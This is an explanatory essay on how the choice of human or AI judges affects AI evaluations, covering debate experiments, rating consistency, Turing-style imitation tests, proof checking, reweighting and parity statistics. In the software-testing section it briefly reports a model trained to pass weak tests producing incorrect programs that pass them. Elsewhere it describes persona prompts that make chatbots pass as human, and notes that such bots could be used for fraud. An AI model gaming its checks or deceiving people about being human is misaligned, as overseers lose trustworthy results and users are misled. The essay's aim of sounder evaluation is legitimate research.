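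In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, while a single adviser lowered the mainstream group's by about 7 and raised the sceptics' by 5. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was about 15 points in the mainstream group and 5 among the sceptics, and the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

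*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used judges selected so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 16 points to 57.6%. But with about 100 people in each of the five conditions, the margin of error on that final figure is about 10 points, so the judges may still have been little better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

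The gains may have been smaller because the judges already had more of the relevant information, or because real beliefs are harder to shift than guesses about an unread story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges on code and logic tasks, suggests two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit. A lay judge who hears two experts disagree about a proof may be unable to check their claims.

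### Ratings without a settled opinion

Debate is meant to help judges find a right answer. But when judges rate harm or helpfulness, there may be no right answer beyond their own opinion, and they may not have an opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recorded preferences are either arbitrary or formed on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

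The researchers drew part of their evidence from the PluriHarms ratings, which score how harmful requests are from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart. Both requests in one pair asked how to drive a nuclear reactor to a dangerous power level while defeating its safety systems, and one person rated one request 100 and the other 0.

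That person may have had a stable view of nuclear sabotage. The version rated 0 was worded more like a technical request to increase power output, and someone without engineering knowledge could have missed the danger. Lack of expertise is less likely to explain another example, from a dataset called PRISM, in which one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

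Most ratings were steadier than this. On the equivalent PluriHarms requests, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other. Still, evaluators can't tell which ratings are steady if they ask each question only once. Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks:

- Repeat some items in a later session. A large change suggests that the judge had no settled opinion.
- Reword some items without changing their meaning. A large change suggests that the judge was responding to the wording.
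- Vary the order in which judges see the items or answers.
- Compare a judge's ratings of different items that concern the same value.

These checks need not be expensive, since evaluators can repeat a small sample. If some yes-or-no verdicts are coin tosses and the rest never change, about half of the coin tosses will change when the question is repeated. So if 10% of all verdicts change, about 20% were arbitrary. The checks can't detect judges who consistently interpret the question differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. To detect that, evaluators have to ask judges how they understood the question.

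What to do with inconsistent judges is less clear. Removing them from the PluriHarms data changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and made the average rating harsher. But a severe judge who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency could favour severe judges as well as thoughtful ones. Reporting how often verdicts change when inconsistent judges are removed is safer than removing them automatically.

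### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, and some are much better than people, as GPT-5 was at recognising its own model's answers. Others are much worse. *Human or Machine?* tested people and nine general-purpose AI models on spoken dialogues. People were right 73% of the time, while the models averaged 45% and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Machine speech featured in 288 of the 430 dialogues, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%.

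Bias explains some of these failures. GPT-4o's audio version was right only 41% of the time because it called almost everything human. It recognised the machine in 27% of ordinary human–machine dialogues and wrongly reported one in only 4% of the human dialogues. Its sensitivity (d') was therefore about 1.2, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.8 or so, even though its accuracy was lower. A judge that the researchers trained specifically for the task was right 96% of the time.

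AI judges did better on text. The Inverse Turing Bench consists of 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego imitation test. In each pair, the judge has to say which witness was human. Hager and colleagues compared AI judges that read the transcripts with the people who had conducted the live interviews:

| Judge | All pairs | AI witness without a persona | AI witness with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
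| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Live interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona prompt that fooled people also fooled the AI judges, though less badly. It did not affect GPTZero, the commercial detector that scored 89.4% overall. However, GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, while both AI judges in the table recognised ELIZA every time. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of modern language models, and ELIZA is not one. An evaluator could use both kinds of judge to cover more of these weaknesses. The AI judges may also have had an advantage because they were newer than the witnesses, so their training data could have included similar text.

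In both tests, the researchers knew who was human, so they could measure each judge's accuracy. They can't do this when nobody can check the work. An AI judge that does well on problems people can check may do badly on harder ones, particularly if it tends to miss the same errors as the system it is judging.

### Proof checkers, tests and outcomes

Some work can be checked without a judge's opinion. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a formal proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, a rule may allow B to follow once A and "A implies B" have both appeared. A computer can check every step without understanding why the result is worth proving.

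Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for checking formal proofs. Formal proofs used to take teams of volunteers (Computational Complexity, 2026), but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Lean gives the same result whoever runs it, whereas confidence in a proof written only in prose would have depended on which specialists read it and how carefully.

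OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on the same day. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error. Xena recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, since a program can correctly prove the wrong statement, but checking this is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

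Checking that a proof is correct doesn't give its readers an understanding of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that until he has studied them himself, his belief is "basically an appeal to authority". Evaluating whether a proof is elegant or easy to learn from still requires human judges, and a student and a professor may disagree.

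Software tests are less conclusive than proofs because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. The programming problems in the experiment by Wen and colleagues came with an average of 34 tests, a much stricter check than the few that judges wrote. Training a model to pass two simple tests produced programs that could pass simple tests without being correct. Evaluators can make this failure less likely by using many varied tests and keeping them out of training.

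Evaluations can also use real outcomes instead of judges' verdicts, such as whether a forecast was right or a chess program won. But outcomes can take years, and a single one may depend heavily on luck. Much professional work, such as the research tasks that Epoch AI graded by hand, also has no obvious outcome to check. Checking a report for factual errors isn't enough, because a report without any can still miss what its reader needed to know.

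For other questions, replacing human judges with AI would change what the evaluation measures. Whether a chatbot comforts someone, changes their mind or passes for human depends on how people react to it. An AI judge could at best predict that reaction, and evaluators would need verdicts from the relevant people to check the prediction.

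## What a claim of human-level or superhuman performance must state

"Human-level" sounds like a property of an AI system alone. When people supply the verdicts, the score also depends on who they are and how the test works. It is an average over the judge population:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here the judge population consists of k groups, wᵢ is the share of judges in group i, and sᵢ is the system's score with that group under a fixed procedure. The procedure includes the task, the time limit, the instructions and the humans the system competes with. A different judge population changes the weights, and a different procedure may change every group's score. A claim must state both the population and the procedure so that another researcher can repeat the measurement.

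### Four claims that share a name

People use "human-level" and similar terms for at least four different claims. In an imitation test, they would mean the following:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity before average judges | The win rate averages 50% over a stated population | Verdicts from a representative sample, with enough judges to rule out a sizeable gap |
| Parity before the best available judges | The most skilled judges anyone can find do no better than chance | Judges with a good record on similar AI systems, and enough time and motivation to use their skill |
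| Parity before any possible judge | Human and AI witnesses produce every possible conversation with the same probability | A mathematical argument about both sources |
| Superiority to a named human baseline | The system scores higher than particular people under a particular procedure | A direct comparison with those people, before the same kind of judges |

An AI that reaches parity before every possible judge also reaches the other two kinds of parity, provided that the human witnesses and the procedure stay the same. The reverse doesn't hold. If half the judges pick the AI 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, the average is 50%, even though every judge can tell the two witnesses apart.

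Human-AI parity under the best available judges implies parity under average judges only if the search for good judges was thorough. For example, a panel of editors might do no better than guessing, while ordinary people pick the AI as the human 73% of the time, as GPT-4.5's interrogators did. Reversing the ordinary people's verdicts would give the right answer 73% of the time, so the editors were not the best available judges.

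No experiment can prove that no possible judge could tell an AI from a human, though a single judge who can tell them apart would disprove this claim. A more modest claim covers only judges with limited computing power, much as cryptographers consider only attackers with such limits. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a variant of the test based on complexity theory, the study of what limited computing resources can achieve. It credits Stuart Shieber with a similar idea in 2007.

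If judges in an imitation test reliably pick the AI over the real person as the human, they must be responding to some difference between the two, so the result rules out the claim that no judge could tell them apart. In other tests, an AI that beats one human baseline may not beat a stronger one. In persuasion, the AI's lead shrank by about half when elite debaters replaced ordinary online workers as the baseline.

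A baseline's name should also include the conditions people worked under. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same two-choice questions about images. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen models beat the first score and six beat the second, so whether the other seven count as "superhuman" depends on when people read the question and how long they could look.

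Even 81.0% understates the best that people can do. On V*, a benchmark for finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but people in the easiest condition scored 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. They advise letting people zoom in on such images or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

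### Reweighting the judges

If researchers publish scores for each group, readers can calculate the average for a different mix. In the San Diego imitation test, LLaMa with a persona won 64.7% of its games among paid workers and 45.4% among students. If workers make up a share w of the judges, its average win rate is:

64.7w + 45.4(1 − w)

Setting this equal to 50 gives:

w = (50 − 45.4) / (64.7 − 45.4) = 4.6 / 19.3 ≈ 0.24

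LLaMa therefore reaches 50% only if at least about 24% of the judges are workers. Its average would be 47% if workers made up 10% of the judges, and 55% if they made up half.

The 24% is much less certain than it looks, because the students' figure comes from only 108 games. If LLaMa's true win rate among students were 40%, which is well within the margin of error, the required share of workers would also be about 40%. If the true rate were 50%, no workers would be needed. The formula also assumes that students question only students and workers question only workers, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a student questioned a worker.

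### When a result carries over

Reweighting assumes that people in the same group respond in the same way wherever they come from. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. To predict the average effect in New York, where people in the example are older, researchers can combine the Los Angeles effects with New York's mix of ages:

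effect in New York = Σ (effect at each age in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers of that age)

This works if age is what makes people respond differently. Suppose the researchers instead recorded language skill, which reflects age but has no influence on the treatment, and found that New Yorkers have higher skill. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may differ and the result needs some adjustment. If they are the same age but learned earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that data on language skill can't distinguish these cases, so the researchers need to know why the populations differ.

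Education can mislead evaluators of AI in the same way. In an invented example, judges who edit AI-written text for a living mistake the AI for the human in 20% of games, and other judges do so in 60%. The researchers record the judges' education but not their editing experience.

| | Share who edit AI text | AI's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the study | 50% | 40% |
| Non-graduates in the study | 10% | 56% |
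| Everyone in the new population | 10% | 56% |

If 80% of the new population are graduates, reweighting by education predicts a win rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 56%, or 43%. The true rate is 56%. Graduates in the study had far more editing experience than graduates elsewhere, so the adjustment makes a system that beats the human witnesses seem to lose to them.

Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, set out general conditions for carrying a result over to a new population. Applied to judges, the main ones are:

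- The researchers measured every trait that both affects the score and differs between the two populations.
- The study included every kind of person in the new population. If nobody over 70 took part, no weighting can supply their verdicts.
- The system, the procedure and the way of recording verdicts stay the same.

Reweighting by age makes sense for the HUMAINE arena, where age had a large effect on which models people preferred. Older voters there also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of contests compared with 9.7% among the youngest group. But Petrova and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific. People over 55 who do paid studies online may know more about computers than most people their age, and census weights can't correct for that.

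Weighting by the usual survey categories is less promising for imitation tests. Age, AI knowledge and chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy at San Diego, so weighting by them would probably not have removed the gap between students and workers. *Cultural Competence in Context* argues that results depend partly on participants' understanding of what AI can do and on the kinds of expertise they share, which censuses don't record. Testing even a hundred people from the new population is usually a better check than an elaborate adjustment, though it would leave a margin of error of about 10 points.

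### A thousand verdicts from twenty judges

Evaluators often report the number of verdicts more prominently than the number of judges. But if one judge is unusually easy to fool, all of that judge's verdicts will tend to favour the AI, so 50 verdicts from one person contain less information about the population than one verdict from each of 50 people.

Suppose judges' true rates of choosing the AI average 50%, with a standard deviation τ of 15 percentage points. A study draws J judges at random and collects n verdicts, the same number from each judge. Its average has two sources of error:

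1. The judges in the sample may be easier or harder to fool than the population. This contributes a variance of τ²/J.
2. Each judge's verdicts vary by chance. For a judge with true rate p, the variance of one verdict is p(1 − p). Averaged over judges, this is 0.5 × 0.5 − τ², or 0.25 − 0.0225 = 0.2275. Dividing by n gives the contribution to the variance of the study's average.

The standard error is the square root of the sum:

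√(τ²/J + 0.2275/n)

For 1,000 verdicts from 20 judges, this is:

√(0.0225/20 + 0.2275/1,000) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

For 1,000 verdicts from 500 judges, it is:

√(0.0225/500 + 0.2275/1,000) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

With 1,000 verdicts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points if they come from 20 judges and 3 points if they come from 500. A formula that treats all the verdicts as independent would give about 3 points in both cases. With 20 judges, even a million verdicts would leave a standard error of 3.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related results such as verdicts from the same judge.

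Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) show how much the unit of analysis can matter by re-examining their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Three Bangla speakers had rated how well emojis from eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, producing 6,960 ratings. A conventional test found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the researchers treated each rater as the unit of analysis, no pair differed significantly.

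Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that they would need 27 raters for a reasonably reliable ranking of the models. With only three raters, no number of extra sentences would be enough.

Larger panels have a milder version of the same problem. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons using safety ratings of 350 conversations by 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, one comparison had a p-value of 0.019 when they ignored who had given which ratings and 0.045 when they took this into account. Many datasets lack the rater identifiers needed for the second calculation.

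### Showing parity

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a passing rule that a system can meet just because the study is small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which is about whether shrinking a model harms its performance, makes the general point that failing to find a difference isn't evidence of equivalence, since a small enough evaluation won't detect any difference.

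To show parity, researchers must choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they would still regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points around 50%, the first test must reject a true win rate of 45% or less, and the second must reject one of 55% or more. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

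None of the three weakest passes at San Diego meets this standard:

| AI witness and judges | Win rate | 90% confidence interval | Smallest margin the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa with persona, students | 45.4% | 37% to 53% | 12.5 points |
| LLaMa without persona, workers | 47.1% | 37% to 57% | 12.7 points |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, workers | 42.1% | 33% to 51% | 17.2 points |

The last column gives the smallest margin, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the win rate's distance from 50%, treating verdicts as independent. The results for LLaMa without a persona are compatible with exact parity, but also with a system that wins only 37% of its games. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin for its own results instead of fixing a margin in advance, so readers can decide whether it is small enough for their purposes.

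A convincing demonstration of parity needs many more verdicts. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number needed for an 80% chance of showing parity within 5 points is:

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of success. The verdicts must be independent. The 20 judges in the earlier example could never show parity within 5 points, because 1.645 times their minimum standard error of 3.4 is about 5.6.

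Researchers also need to justify the margin they choose. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether an AI system can replace a human annotator (someone who labels data), and bases the margin on how much human annotators usually differ from each other. This gives the margin a practical meaning, but careless annotators would differ more, which would make parity easier to claim.

A company may want to show only that its system is at least as good as people. This claim, called *non-inferiority*, requires only the lower of the two tests. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a model that was better than the human annotators passed a non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time and an equivalence test 3.0% of the time. The low pass rate for equivalence was correct because the model was not equivalent to the annotators.

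### Measuring ability or measuring effects on people

Critics see the judges' influence as a reason to stop using human-judged tests to measure AI ability. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) argues for moving beyond human judges and beyond using human performance as the reference. In *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that language models arguably pass, but calls them "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect. On this view, a pass is better evidence of people's readiness to see a mind than of what the machine can do.

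An August 2026 article in *Science*, "The next Turing tests", extends the criticism to the idea of human-likeness as a yardstick. Its authors include Hernández-Orallo and Laura Weidinger, who led the STAR red-teaming study. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, they propose three standpoints for evaluating AI:

- *Diversity* asks whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of placing all systems on one ladder towards "superhuman" intelligence.
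- *Partnership* asks whether working with the system empowers people or makes them lose skills.
- *Systemicity* asks whether using it benefits society as a whole, including over the long term.

These would make fooling a judge less important, but a claim would still need to specify the people involved. A tutoring system might help confident students think for themselves and make anxious ones dependent on it. An average over both groups would have the same weakness as LLaMa's combined win rate.

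The opposing view is that some tests should measure effects on ordinary people. In UC San Diego's announcement, Ben Bergen says the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. He considers this important because many people would like to use bots to obtain others' social security numbers, win their votes or sell them products. A chatbot can be used to defraud people who believe it is a person, even if it isn't intelligent.

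The critics are right about general ability. LLaMa's win rate changed by 19 points when paid workers replaced students as judges, but its capability did not change. The critics' argument is much weaker for persuasion or companionship, where the ability largely consists of affecting people. But anyone who defends a test for this reason has to choose judges who resemble the people affected.

Gonçalves defends Turing on different grounds, arguing that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky treated the test as a conceptual foundation for their field and never considered running it. Practical contests became prominent only in the early 1990s. If this is right, the problems with scores from modern imitation tests don't discredit Turing's original proposal, though they still matter to anyone who publishes or relies on such a score.

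### What to disclose about the judges

Many published evaluations omit basic facts about the people involved. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced image-question benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) found that 17 of 29 papers with human annotators gave no demographic information about them, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity.

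McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Under this standard, developers should report who any human graders were, how they graded and how well they agreed. For a human baseline, developers should report who took part, how they recruited participants, what they did to get people's best performance and how the human test differed from the AI's. McCaslin and colleagues also note that some reports describe models as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

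STREAM concerns benchmarks with set questions. Evaluations that depend on people's verdicts or reactions need more detail about the judges:

| What to disclose | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Who the judges were, how the researchers recruited them and whom they excluded | Applying one group's verdict to everyone |
| Results and numbers of verdicts for each main group | Missing opposite results within an average, or being unable to reweight it |
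| The number of judges, with an anonymous identifier for each judge's verdicts | Reporting a margin of error that is too small |
| Judges' training in the field, experience with similar AI systems and accuracy on items with known answers | Concluding that a difference doesn't exist because these judges missed it |
| Pay, bonuses and any cost of a wrong verdict | Mistaking lack of effort for lack of ability |
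| Instructions, time limit, practice and feedback | Crediting the AI with an advantage that came from the procedure |
| Agreement between judges, and between the same judge's verdicts on repeated items | Treating arbitrary answers as settled opinions |
| Dates of judging, and verdicts on fixed reference models | Mistaking a change in people's standards for a change in the AI |
| Who formed the human baseline, how they prepared and whether they also served as judges | Presenting a win over casual participants as a win over experts, or confusing weak opponents with lenient judges |

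For LLaMa, a claim with the most important of these facts might read: "In 139 text games of up to five minutes, paid Prolific workers chose LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona prompt over another Prolific worker 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 73%). The judges received no feedback between rounds."
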